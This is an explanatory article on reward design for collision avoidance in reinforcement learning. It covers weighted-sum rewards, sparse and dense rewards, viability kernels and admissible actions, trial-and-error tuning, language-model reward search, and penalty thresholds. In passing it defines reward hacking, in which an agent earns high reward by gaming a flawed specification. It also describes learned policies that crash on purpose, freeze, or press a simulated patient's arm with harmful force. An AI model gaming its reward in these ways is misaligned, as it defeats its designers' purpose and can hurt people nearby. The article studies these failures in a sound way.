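# Collision avoidance and goal-reaching in reinforcement learning: reward weights, sparse rewards and admissible actions

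## What does an agent have to balance when it must reach a goal without colliding?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, or *agent*, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to make the total as large as possible. Engineers use these methods to train wheeled robots, self-driving cars, drones and robot arms to move through space. In nearly all of these tasks, the agent must reach a goal without hitting anything on the way. These aims conflict because staying far from every obstacle can make a robot late or keep it from reaching the goal at all, while passing close to obstacles to save time makes a collision more likely.

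Designers usually combine goal-reaching and collision avoidance into a single reward, using weights they pick by hand. These weights cause a lot of trouble, and much research tries to fix them or do without them.

### A robot crossing a room

Suppose a wheeled robot has to cross ten metres of cluttered room. Xu, Liu and colleagues simulated almost exactly this task in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Navigation*. A small ground robot with a laser scanner must reach a goal on the far side of an obstacle field, and walls prevent it from going around the obstacles.

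The *state* $s_t$ is everything at time step $t$ that matters for what happens next: the robot's position, heading and speed, and where the obstacles are. A real robot senses only part of the state and has to act on that part. The *action* $a_t$ is the command for the next fraction of a second, here a forward speed and a turning speed. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in each state, usually a neural network. The *reward* $r_t$ is the number the agent receives after each action. States, actions, rewards and the rule by which one state leads to the next make up a *Markov decision process*, the field's standard mathematical model.

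Training aims at the *return*, the sum of rewards from now on:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In an example with $\gamma = 0.99$ from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 from 15 steps away and 0.84 from 17. Discounting therefore already gives the agent some reason to reach the goal sooner. It also makes distant crashes matter less, since at the same $\gamma$ a penalty 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its size.

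The *value function* $V_\pi(s)$ is the return an agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows policy $\pi$. The *action-value function* $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. Many algorithms estimate one of these functions from experience and then favour the actions that lead to high value.

One attempt at the crossing is an *episode*. It usually ends when the robot reaches the goal, hits something or runs out of time, and *Hybrid Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation* (2025) gives a separate reward for each of these endings. Ending an episode also cuts off all later reward, good or bad. If every step carries a small penalty and a crash ends the episode, a robot that hasn't yet learned to find the goal may do best by driving straight into the nearest wall. To discourage the policy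 from learning to crash immediately, *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) scales the reward terms in its mobile-robot task to run from −1 to 1 instead of from −1 to 0.

### One number for two aims

A typical *weighted-sum reward* for the crossing looks like this:

$$r_t = w_g\,\mathbf{1}[\text{goal}] + w_p\,(d_{t-1} - d_t) - w_\tau - w_c\,\mathbf{1}[\text{collision}]$$

Here $d_t$ is the distance to the goal after step $t$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the event in brackets happens and 0 otherwise.

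The goal bonus $w_g$ rewards completing the task. The progress term rewards every metre of approach, so a robot that has never found the goal can still learn which direction is better. In this form it also penalises every metre of retreat, and without discounting it adds up over an episode to $w_p$ times the net distance gained, whatever the route. The time penalty $w_\tau$ discourages delay. *GLST* (2026), a navigation system for robots that visit a chain of goals, uses a constant per-step penalty to discourage standing still and oscillating. The *collision penalty* $w_c$ applies when the robot hits something. Robots that move among people often get an extra term, and *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey, describes penalties for coming uncomfortably close to a person.

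Xu and colleagues tried many combinations of reward values in a grid search and chose a goal bonus of 20, a progress weight of 1, a collision penalty of 4 and no time penalty. The progress term was necessary for training, which went better when that term was small relative to the goal bonus. The robot could learn without a collision penalty, presumably because it lost the goal bonus when it crashed anyway, but a moderate penalty sped up learning and improved the result.

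Other teams choose very different reward weights. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a car-like robot to escape a dead end, with a reward of 500 for reaching the goal and penalties of 100 for a minor collision and 500 for a crash. The designers wanted safety to outweigh the smaller reward terms because a collision can wedge the car in a pose it can't escape and can damage real hardware. They also added a small reward for any movement to discourage *freezing*, in which the robot stays still or circles safely because the expected penalty for moving towards the goal is larger than the reward.

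If the designer keeps only the goal bonus and the collision penalty, the result is a *sparse reward*, which gives information only at a few events. Adding the progress term makes the reward *dense*, because it gives guidance at nearly every step. The time cost also applies at every step, but it is the same everywhere, so it doesn't indicate where to go. Adding guidance terms to speed up learning is called *reward shaping*. Sparse rewards are hard to learn from because an untrained agent may act for a very long time before it earns anything. With dense rewards, there is a risk that the guidance changes which behaviour is best.

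*Reward hacking*, or specification gaming, means earning high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) object in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that both names imply the agent is at fault when it correctly optimises a flawed reward.

Even without reward hacking, a collision penalty does not encourage extra clearance, because it is the same everywhere outside the obstacle. A path one millimetre from a wall is penalised no more than a path half a metre away, and any time penalty favours whichever is shorter. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, measured the effect on a simulated robot arm that had to reach past two pillars it could not sense. The arm trained without a penalty for closeness kept a minimum clearance of 9.6 mm. Adding the penalty raised the minimum clearance to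 47.9 mm and lengthened the path by about 19%.

### Safe now and safe later

Suppose the robot is heading for a wide wall at 2 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by at most 1 metre per second every second. It needs $v^2/2b = 2$ metres to stop, where $v$ is its speed and $b$ its braking rate. If the wall is 1.5 metres away and too wide to steer around, the robot can no longer avoid a crash, even though it hasn't hit anything yet.

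Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, set out the vocabulary for this. The *failure set* $F$ holds the states that count as a collision. The *viability kernel* $K$ holds the states from which some policy can avoid the failure set for ever. For the robot and the wall, with $d$ now standing for the distance to the wall:

$$F = \{(d,v) : d \le 0\}, \qquad K = \{(d,v) : d > v^2/2b\}$$

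The dangerous states are those in which the agent has not yet collided but can no longer avoid a collision. Robotics calls them *inevitable collision states*. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) applies the concept to aircraft. Among fixed obstacles, a wheeled robot can always make itself safe by stopping in time, but a fixed-wing aircraft in a valley cannot stop in flight.

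An action is *admissible* in state $s$ if a collision can still be avoided from the next state on, that is, if the next state lies in $K$. For example, suppose the robot is 2.5 metres from the wall, again moving at 2 metres per second, and receives a new command every 0.2 seconds. If it coasts, it ends the step 2.1 metres away and needs 2 metres to stop, so coasting is admissible. If it speeds up by 1 metre per second every second, it ends the step 2.08 metres away and needs 2.42 metres to stop. Speeding up is therefore inadmissible, because it makes a crash unavoidable even though the robot has not yet reached the wall. After one step of coasting, coasting is no longer admissible, because another 0.2 seconds would leave the robot 1.7 metres from the wall when it needs 2 metres to stop.

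The literature has several names for this idea. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "viable action", and *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) uses "viable set" for the state-action pairs that lead back into the kernel. The concept is useful because, according to the 2021 paper, a policy is safe if and only if it chooses only such actions from viable states. An agent that can tell which actions are admissible can therefore stay safe by checking one step at a time, without planning its whole route.

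The kernel is hard to find. When the dynamics are known and there are few enough states to list, it can be computed with a procedure described in *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018). The procedure starts with every state-action pair that doesn't fail immediately, removes the pairs that lead to a state with no remaining actions, and repeats the removal until nothing changes. A robot moving among strangers has too many states to list and no perfect model of the dynamics. When outcomes are partly random, avoiding failure for ever may also be impossible to guarantee, so the definition in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* requires only a high probability of avoiding it over a fixed number of steps.

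### Keeping score

Researchers report how well an agent does in several ways, and the differences matter when comparing their results.

- The *success rate* is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal in time without a collision. Hao calls it the "safe success rate", which separates it from reaching the goal after a scrape.
- *Collisions per episode* is the average number of collisions in one attempt. It can exceed one only where the episode carries on after contact.
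- The *collision-free rate per time step* is the share of time steps at which an agent is not in collision. Yu, Yu and Gao (2022), in *Learning Control Admissibility Models with Graph Neural Networks for Multi-Agent Navigation*, use a measure of this kind for crowds of up to 512 agents, averaged over all of them.
- The *timeout rate* is the share of episodes in which the clock runs out first.

Per-step collision-free rates make an agent look safer than per-episode rates do. If collisions happened independently at each step, a per-step rate of 99.9% would leave only about 61% of 500-step episodes collision-free. Real collisions cluster, so the true share could be a good deal higher, but it can't be calculated from the per-step rate alone.

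A worse problem is that a robot can score perfectly on the collision measures by never moving, as long as nothing else in the room moves either. It would have zero collisions per episode and a collision-free rate of 100%, but also a success rate of zero and a timeout rate of 100%. Collision measures therefore mean little without a measure of how often the robot reaches its goal.

Xu and colleagues' results show a milder version of this. They compared a plain reinforcement-learning policy with the Dynamic Window Approach, a classical non-learning planner, in environments the policy had not trained in. The learned policy succeeded in 65% of runs and the planner in 43%. But the planner's failed runs lasted 88.6 seconds on average before a collision or a timeout, against 8.0 seconds for the learned policy. Xu and colleagues take long survival as a sign of safety, which seems partly fair, although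 a robot can also survive longer by making no progress towards the goal.

### What a crash is worth

Any weighted-sum reward sets how bad a crash is relative to not arriving, even if the designer never worked out the ratio. The example below uses Xu and colleagues' weights and their ten-metre path, ignores discounting, and assumes that any crash happens halfway and ends the episode. A collision-free crossing earns 20 for the goal and 10 for progress. A crash earns 5 for progress, minus the penalty. Staying parked earns nothing. The first row uses the actual penalty of 4, and the other rows use larger penalties for comparison.

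| Collision penalty | Clean crossing | Crash halfway | Parked | Crash risk above which parking earns more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 1 | 0 | none |
| 100 | 30 | −95 | 0 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 30 | −995 | 0 | 2.9% |

With the penalty at 4, even a certain crash beats staying put. This does less harm than it sounds in a simulator where a clean crossing is available and earns far more than either. On a public road it would be alarming. Knox and colleagues made the same comparison for nine published reward functions for self-driving cars and found that under seven of them a drive that crashes halfway earns more than leaving the car parked. They also worked out the crash rate at which driving and parking break even. By their rough estimate, all nine rewards would favour driving at crash rates worse than those of a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. (One of the nine came from a racing game,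 and the calculation leaves out the discounting that nearly all of the papers used in training.)

With a higher collision penalty, driving stops being worthwhile at a lower risk of crashing, so a learner that still crashes often may settle on not moving at all. Passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators all have a stake in how large the penalty is, but Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether a reward reflects their interests. In practice, whoever tunes the weights decides. For all eight driving publications whose authors described their process to Knox and colleagues, the researchers had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

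A designer can either choose how heavily to penalize collisions relative to delay or use a training method that doesn't require that choice. Massiani and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, some finite penalty is always large enough to make the best policy safe, and that a larger one does no harm in theory. Yu and colleagues avoid setting a penalty in training by learning which actions are admissible and picking the one among them that best serves the goal. They still used a weighted sum to score the trained agents: 10 for reaching the goal, −0.1 for each step and −1 for each step in collision, so one step in collision counts as much as ten steps of delay.

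## Why do reward weights that work in one environment fail in another?

A designer usually tunes a collision penalty by watching the robot in one environment and stopping when it behaves well. But many penalties produce the same good behaviour there, and some of them produce very different behaviour in other environments.

### Two rooms, one penalty

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, a penalty of 0.1 for each step and a penalty of $c$ for a collision, which ends the episode. Rewards are undiscounted, and for simplicity the step penalty covers the whole route even if the agent crashes partway. The agent can take a 10-step shortcut, take a 30-step detour or wait out the 100-step episode for a total penalty of 10. In room A, the collision risk is 5% on the shortcut and 2% on the detour. Room B has routes of the same length but more obstacles, which raise the risks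 to 20% and 10%.

A route of $n$ steps with collision risk $p$ has the expected return

$$G = 10(1-p) - 0.1n - pc$$

In room A this gives $8.5 - 0.05c$ for the shortcut and $6.8 - 0.02c$ for the detour. In room B it gives $7 - 0.2c$ for the shortcut and $6 - 0.1c$ for the detour.

| Penalty $c$ | A: shortcut | A: detour | B: shortcut | B: detour | Waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
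| 20 | 7.5 | 6.4 | 3 | 4 | −10 | A: shortcut; B: detour |
| 100 | 3.5 | 4.8 | −13 | −4 | −10 | detour in both |
| 500 | −16.5 | −3.2 | −93 | −44 | −10 | A: detour; B: waiting |

Suppose the designer wants the robot to take the detour. If they tune the weight in room B, they may well settle on 20, but with that weight the robot will take the shortcut in room A and crash two and a half times as often as necessary. Tuning in room A may lead them to choose 500, which will make the robot freeze in room B. The learning algorithm has worked correctly in every case, since it found the behaviour with the highest return.

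The detour is the best choice in room A for any $c$ between about 57 and 840, and in room B for any $c$ between 10 and 160. With $g$ for the goal bonus, $k$ for the step cost, $n_1, p_1$ for the shortcut, $n_2, p_2$ for the detour and $W$ for the number of steps in a full wait, the limits are

$$\frac{k(n_2-n_1)}{p_1-p_2} - g \;<\; c \;<\; \frac{g + k(W-n_2)}{p_2} - g$$

Only $g$ and $k$ come from the designer's reward. The other quantities describe the room and the time limit, and changing them shifts the range of workable penalties. For example, doubling the time limit to 200 steps raises the freezing point in room B from 160 to 260.

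A penalty between 57 and 160 would have worked in both rooms, so tuning on both at once would have helped. Finding a shared penalty gets harder as rooms are added. In a third room where the shortcut carries a 60% risk and the detour 30%, the agent prefers waiting once $c$ passes 47. This is below the 57 required in room A, so no single penalty produces the detour in all three rooms.

If a penalty of 500 accurately reflects how bad a crash is, the robot should wait in room B, and lowering the penalty to get it moving would be a mistake. At $c = 500$ the agent takes the detour only if its collision risk is below 3.3%, while at $c = 20$ it accepts a risk of up to 57%. People can disagree about how much risk is acceptable, but the designer in the example didn't consider this. They picked 500 because it produced the detour in room A, where 60 or 800 would have worked just as well.

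The risks also depend on how well the robot steers. An untrained robot might crash on 30% of its detours even in room A, and with $c = 500$ it would do better to stand still, so it may never get the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues point out that the penalty needed to discourage collisions without discouraging driving depends on the current policy, and generally has to rise as the policy improves. They suggest setting the true penalty to one people would accept on a real road, then starting training with a smaller penalty and gradually raising it to the true value.

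### What published systems charge for a collision

The table below compares five published rewards. The first is for the ground robot of Xu and colleagues. The second and third come from driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined. One of those systems takes a car across an intersection with a blocked view, and the other, LeTS-Drive, steers a car through a crowd. The fourth comes from *Variational Autoencoders for Exteroceptive Perception in Reinforcement Learning-Based Collision Avoidance* (Larsen, Barlaug and Rasheed, 2024), which trained a simulated model ship to follow a path among land and other vessels. The last is the starting reward in *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model rewrites the reward for a robot that crosses a crowd.

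| System | Goal bonus | Cost per step | Collision penalty | How the authors chose the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot among obstacles | 20 | none | 4 | grid search |
| Car at a blocked intersection | 1 | 0.01 | 10 | trial and error |
| Robot in a crowd (EvoNav's starting reward) | 10 | none | 20 | simplified from an earlier system |
| Model ship | none | 1, offset by up to 2 for following the path | 1,000 | closely follows an earlier paper |
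| Car in a crowd (LeTS-Drive) | none | 0.1, and 0.1 more when accelerating | 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), with speed v in m/s | trial and error |

Each reward has its own scale, so the raw crash penalties aren't comparable until they are converted into delay. At the intersection, the penalty for a crash equals that for 1,000 steps of waiting, or 200 seconds at 0.2 seconds per step. In LeTS-Drive, the penalty for a crash at 5 metres per second is 25,500, and the penalty for delay is 0.1 per tenth of a second, so a crash equals about seven hours of delay. Both teams told Knox and colleagues that they had tuned their rewards by trial and error.

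None of the reasons in the last column is based on an estimate of the harm a collision would cause. Larsen and colleagues explain that they set the collision penalty at 1,000 to encourage collision avoidance, and that they assumed a sparse reward would be infeasible because the episodes were so long and there were so many ways to fail. Under these rewards, a ship that sits still loses 1 per step for up to 2,000 steps, so without discounting it can lose about twice as much as one that crashes immediately. This isn't a problem for a ship that can follow its path, where it earns up to 1 per step, but a ship stuck behind an obstacle can lose less by ramming it.

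Zhao and colleagues chose their starting reward for clarity and generality and didn't claim it was optimal. In the code as printed, the term meant to guide the robot rewards distance from the start in any direction, so a robot walking away from its goal would earn it too. The language model was supposed to improve on this reward, so the error may not have mattered much, but it shows how easy it is to make a mistake when writing a reward by hand.

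Knox and colleagues derived the break-even crash rates of the nine driving rewards from the probability of success $p$ at which the gamble of driving is worth exactly as much as parking:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

If $p$ is the success probability at which driving and parking have the same expected reward, the distance per collision at that probability is $\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right)$ times the length of the route. In the paper's example, success is worth 10, parking −5 and a crash −10, so $p$ is 0.25 and driving scores as well as parking even with three crashes for every success. On a one-kilometre route, that means one collision every 0.83 kilometres.

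Only the intersection reward and LeTS-Drive passed the simpler test of ranking a parked car above one that is certain to crash. LeTS-Drive was the strictest of the nine, but its threshold for acceptable driving still allows crashes at 2,000 times the estimated rate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Its penalty runs into the thousands, but only its size relative to the other terms matters.

One defence of these rewards is that they were meant to get a simulated car to learn, not for use on real roads, and a lenient penalty gets the car driving. I think this is a reasonable defence of the papers, because they did produce working policies, but it is a poor reason to copy their reward weights.

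### Tuning by trial and error

Trial and error fits the reward to the designer's test setup, which Knox and colleagues note can include the learning algorithm and the length of training. Designers probably train their final agent for longer than the agents they used for tuning, so the reward is applied to a more capable policy than the one it was tuned for. Comparisons between algorithms also favour the one the designer used while tuning. Other laboratories often can't check for these problems, because only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely gave the full reward, the discount factor, the conditions for ending an episode and the length of a time step.

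In 2021 they knew of no research on the effects of this practice. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) took up the question in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, with a controlled study that imitated the conditions in which experts usually design rewards. They found evidence of overfitting there too, as well as a mistake in the experts' method. Experts tended to judge how good a single action was in a single state, while a learning algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over the whole episode.

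Rewards that rank single steps sensibly can still rank whole episodes badly when they are added up. Suppose a step towards the goal earns 1, standing still earns 0 and a collision earns −5. Ten steps forward followed by a crash earn 5 in total, while standing still earns 0, so an agent that maximizes total reward will choose to crash rather than stand still.

Designers can catch such faults before training by comparing whole trajectories. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric of how well a person's preferences between sets of trajectories agree with those the reward implies. The paper warns that the metric will mislead if people's stated preferences don't reflect what they really believe.

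Knox and colleagues suggest tuning only the guidance terms by trial and error, and changing the true reward only if watching the agent changes the designer's mind about what the task is. They also propose using money as the unit of reward for self-driving cars. Designers would then have to state the cost of a crash before seeing which value makes the car drive well, but this would not solve the freezing problem.

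### One reward for each environment

If a designer can find a good penalty for each room but not one that works in all of them, perhaps they should tune a separate reward for each room and let a computer combine them. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) tried this in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. Their method treats the reward tuned in each environment as evidence about a single true reward that the designer has in mind but can't write down.

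Let $\theta$ be the true weights, $\tilde\theta_i$ the weights the designer chose in environment $M_i$, and $\xi_i$ the path that is best under those chosen weights. The method assumes that designers choose well most of the time, in the sense that

$$P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta, M_i) \propto \exp\big(\kappa\, R(\xi_i;\theta)\big)$$

where $R(\xi_i;\theta)$ is the true reward of that path and $\kappa$ says how reliable the designer is. Multiplying these probabilities over all environments, together with a prior, gives a probability for every possible $\theta$. The robot then plans with the average of that distribution.

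A designer might choose a penalty of 300 in room A and 50 in room B. A penalty of 300 produces the detour in A but freezes the robot in B, while 50 produces the detour in B but sends the robot down the shortcut in A. Their average, 175, also freezes it in B. The method instead uses the path each penalty produced. The detour in A suggests a true penalty between 57 and 840, and the detour in B suggests one between 10 and 160. Together, they roughly point to the overlap, from 57 to 160, which contains neither of the designer's penalties.

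Ratner and colleagues tested designing a reward separately for each environment with 30 people who designed rewards for a grid world and 60 who set four weights for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Everyone also used the usual method of designing one reward for all the environments at once. Designing separately took 51.4% less time on average, and in new environments the resulting plans had 69.8% less *regret*, the true reward lost by planning with the designed reward. Part of that reduction in regret could have come from the statistical inference alone, so they applied the same inference to the usual method, and separate design still had significantly lower regret.

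The benefit of separate design depends on how the terrain types are distributed across the environments. Separate design did best when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant types. When every environment contained all five, it did about as well as the usual method, because the designer still had to weigh all five against one another each time. Separate design saved a significant amount of time with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine.

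The study also made the job easier than it is in practice. Ratner and colleagues showed participants the path that the true reward would produce and asked them to reproduce it, whereas a real designer has to decide what the path should be. Participants could see the effect of a new weight by running a planner. In reinforcement learning, testing a new weight means training an agent, and five environments could require five rounds of tuning. The method also assumes that a single true reward exists. If someone insists on the detour in all three rooms above, no reward of this form fits, so the method cannot infer one.

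The method builds on *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which argues that a robot should treat its reward as an observation about what the designer wanted in the training environments, and plan cautiously where the designer's intention is unclear. This reduces the harm from a badly specified reward, but it can make the robot freeze again. Tuning only in room A establishes that $c$ lies between 57 and 840. If the robot assumes the worst case, 840, in room B, it will wait.

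All of this depends on tuning in the right environments, and designers may not be good at picking them. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that picks the next test environment for the designer. Starting from six random environments, the method led to better driving rewards than picking environments at random or picking the ones that looked hardest. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a road with just two other vehicles where the self-driving car crashed.

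### Weights that change with the state

Another option is to let the weights vary as the robot moves. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *State-Dependent Objective Coordination for End-to-End Balance and Navigation* for a two-wheeled robot that has to keep its balance while it drives around obstacles. Their reward is

$$r = \beta(s)\,r_{\text{bal}} + (1-\beta(s))\,r_{\text{nav}} + r_{\text{safe}}, \qquad \beta(s) = \min\!\left(\frac{2|\theta|}{\pi},\,1\right)$$

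where $\theta$ is now the robot's forward or backward tilt. Upright, the robot gets nearly all of its reward from navigation, and the further it tips, the more balance counts. The term $r_{\text{safe}}$ discourages excessive speed and risky acceleration.

In 30.4% of updates during training, the change that would improve balance opposed the one that would improve navigation. At low tilt, balance had about 36 times as much influence on the policy as navigation, while at medium and high tilt their influence was nearly equal. This variation is a decent argument against using one weight throughout.

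The trained robot succeeded in 98% of runs on a fixed obstacle map and 95% on the hardest random maps. When Huang and colleagues let the learner choose the weight based on the state, the success rates were 57% and 74%. When the weight adapted to recent progress but was the same in every state, every run timed out. The physical robot succeeded in 95% of runs with no further training.

However, the comparison leaves out the most obvious alternative, a well-tuned constant $\beta$. The trained robot hardly tips. Its largest tilt averaged 0.14 radians per run in simulation, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.09. The weight on navigation was therefore almost always above 0.9 by the end of training, and a constant weight in that range might have done nearly as well. The changing weight may have mattered mostly early in training, when the robot still fell over often.

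The designers still set the formula for $\beta$ by hand, along with the coefficients inside each term, including the collision penalty. Because that penalty is part of $r_{\text{nav}}$, the robot is penalized less for a collision the further it has tipped.

The same thing happens if a designer varies the weights to fix the two rooms. Suppose the collision penalty is $5/p_2$, so that it shrinks as the detour becomes riskier. The penalty is then 250 in room A, 50 in room B and about 17 in the third room, and the robot takes the detour in all three. Any numerator from about 1.2 to 14 would also work. Under this rule, though, a collision counts for less in places where collisions are more likely. That may be fine as a way to keep a learner moving, but it would be a strange measure of how much a collision matters to the people in the crowded room.

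### Handing the search to a language model

Tuning reward weights by trial and error is slow, so many researchers now have a language model do it. The model writes a reward as computer code, a learning algorithm trains an agent with it, and the model revises the code based on the results. This automates most of the tuning, but the designer still has to define a good result, which includes deciding how much collisions matter relative to delay.

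EvoNav does this in three stages, to avoid training a full policy for every candidate reward. It starts with eight candidates and revises them over ten generations without training any policies, by checking how well each one ranks recorded trajectories. A rule determines the correct ranking by considering success first, then progress, then collision. For the next 16 rounds, EvoNav trains small policies briefly, and for the last three it trains full policies for ten million steps each. The search cost about $5, compared with $18 for CARD, an earlier method.

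Zhao and colleagues compared the resulting reward with the hand-designed reward of an existing system, CrowdNav++, using the same policy network so only the reward differed. In a simulated crowd whose members sometimes changed their minds about where to go, the success rate rose from 89.4% to 93.2% and the collision rate fell from 7.9% to 4.5%. But the robot also spent more time in places where people were about to walk. The measure of these intrusions rose from 4.2 to 7.7 in that crowd, and from 3.1 to 8.9 in a more predictable one.

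Choosing between a robot that hits fewer people and one that cuts across fewer people's paths requires weighing collisions against intrusions. Nobody wrote that weight down; it is implicit in how the language model picked the best candidates. In the two later stages, the model received the success rate, navigation time, path length, intrusion time and distance from people, but not the collision rate. A collision lowers the success rate exactly as much as a timeout does, so the success rate doesn't separate the two.

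The last stage cut collisions from 5.9% to 4.5% of runs but raised timeouts from 1.4% to 2.3%, while the success rate barely changed. Most people would accept that result, but it is the same trade-off between crashing and not arriving that a collision penalty controls. The published tests also used the same simulator as EvoNav's search, a 12-metre square with up to 20 people who avoid each other and ignore the robot. How well the evolved rewards would work in a different kind of space is an open question.

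*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six methods of this kind on simulated walking, object handling and care tasks, none of which is crowd navigation. Generating many candidates has some value, since in one run on a button-pressing task the best of eight rewards led to 89% success and the worst to none. Further rounds brought diminishing returns. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that most of the rewards are weighted sums and the later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients, as human designers did before.

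The paper also tested 30 design choices for the search procedure, many of them from published methods, and only four clearly helped across tasks. So a method for designing rewards can overfit the tasks its inventors tried it on, just as a reward can overfit one room. But a method tuned on a few tasks can also work well on others. The researchers tuned a simple method of their own on four tasks, and it and a close variant ranked first and second across all 21 tasks. They still ranked first and second when the researchers excluded the tasks used in development.

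However, high scores did not guarantee acceptable behaviour. In one care task, a simulated robot had to scratch a patient's itch. A policy trained with an automatically designed reward scored well on the benchmark's main measure, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored badly on the benchmark's separate measure based on human preferences.

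## How large must a collision penalty be, and when does no penalty work?

The range of workable penalties differs from room to room, so a designer might skip tuning and choose a very large penalty. The theorem of Massiani and colleagues mentioned earlier supports this, provided that an action in a given state always has the same result and that a crash, once unavoidable, follows within a limited number of steps. Under these conditions, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy is safe and does the original task as well as any safe policy can. A value function with these properties is called a *safe value function*.

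### The threshold

With time divided into steps, any collision penalty $c$ above the following threshold is large enough:

$$c^\star = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{out}}-R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]$$

- $\gamma$ is the discount factor.
- $T$ is the largest number of steps for which the agent can put off a crash once it has left the viability kernel.
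- $R_U$ is the highest reward per step in any state outside the kernel.
- $R_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward for any action that does not lead into the kernel, and $R_{\text{in}}$ is the lowest reward for any action that does.
- $V_{\min}$ is the value of the worst state in the kernel, for an agent that acts as well as it safely can.

The proof compares two policies. Suppose one of them leaves the kernel at some step. The other copies it up to that step, then takes an admissible action and stays safe from there on. Both earn the same rewards until they part. After that, the policy that left can earn at most $R_{\text{out}}$ once and $R_U$ per step until the crash, and it pays the penalty at most $T$ steps after leaving. The copy earns at least $R_{\text{in}}$ and then $V_{\min}$. Leaving the kernel is therefore never worthwhile if

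$$R_{\text{out}} + \gamma\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} - c\,\gamma^{T}\right] \;<\; R_{\text{in}} + \gamma V_{\min}$$

and solving for $c$ gives the threshold. A policy that never crashes never pays the penalty, so raising $c$ lowers the scores of unsafe policies and leaves the ranking of the safe ones as it was. That is why a larger penalty does no harm in theory.

Suppose every step earns between 0 and 1 and the worst safe state is worth 0. The robot that drove at a wall at 2 metres per second can brake for at most two seconds, or 10 steps of 0.2 seconds, before it stops or crashes. At 10 metres per second with the same brakes, it can brake for up to 50 steps.

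| Discount factor | Crash within 10 steps | Crash within 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 13 | 68 |
| 0.9 | 23 | 2,147 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty 50 steps away counts for about 0.5% of its size, so it must be very large to outweigh the rewards that come before it.

### Which rewards need a large penalty

The penalties in the table are sufficient, but much smaller ones may also work, because the calculation allows for the agent earning 1 per step even after a crash has become unavoidable. If the only reward is a bonus at the goal, and the goal lies inside the kernel, the agent earns nothing once a crash is unavoidable. The threshold is then zero or below, so any positive penalty is large enough.

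Massiani and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When the reward was 1 at the desired equilibrium and 0 everywhere else, any positive penalty for failure worked. Rewarding the satellite for being near the right distance, whatever its speed, raised the required penalty to 111, because the satellite could collect reward while moving too fast to recover. Subtracting reward for high speed and thrust raised the required penalty to 136, because from some safe states the satellite would otherwise score better by failing early and ending the deductions.

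Dense navigation rewards can have both faults. A progress term may reward a robot for racing towards a wall it can no longer avoid, and a time penalty reduces the robot's return for each step it survives. Suppose the designer subtracted 1 from every reward in the table, so that the rewards ran from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, and some safe state offered nothing better than −1 per step forever. At a discount factor of 0.99 and 50 steps, the threshold would rise from 68 to 167.

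Making the agent more far-sighted reduces the penalty needed, but only up to a point. In another of the paper's examples, a robot can drive off the edge of a shelf, and the formula gives the exact minimum penalty. As the agent looks further ahead, that minimum first falls and then rises, because the agent also gives more weight to the negative rewards it must take while driving to the far end of the shelf.

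Penalising a failure earlier also helps. If the penalty applies when the robot goes over the edge instead of when it hits the floor, $T$ drops to zero. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, this cuts the threshold from 2,147 to about 2.1. But the designer has to know when failure becomes unavoidable, which is obvious at the edge of a shelf but much harder to identify in a crowd.

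### Why a huge penalty fails in practice

Designers can seldom compute the threshold, because they don't know $T$, $V_{\min}$ or the kernel. A related result in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), which penalises the agent on every step after a failure, forever, also requires a known limit on the number of steps to failure. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a limit of 10 steps, the proof requires a penalty above about 0.11 per step, or about 11 in total after discounting.

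Some standard models have no such limit. In one simple model of walking, a robot that is bound to fall can take infinitely many steps before it does. Massiani and colleagues reply that real machines don't do this, and compare the case to a honeybee landing. The bee slows down as it approaches a surface so that, in theory, it never arrives, but in reality its legs touch the surface.

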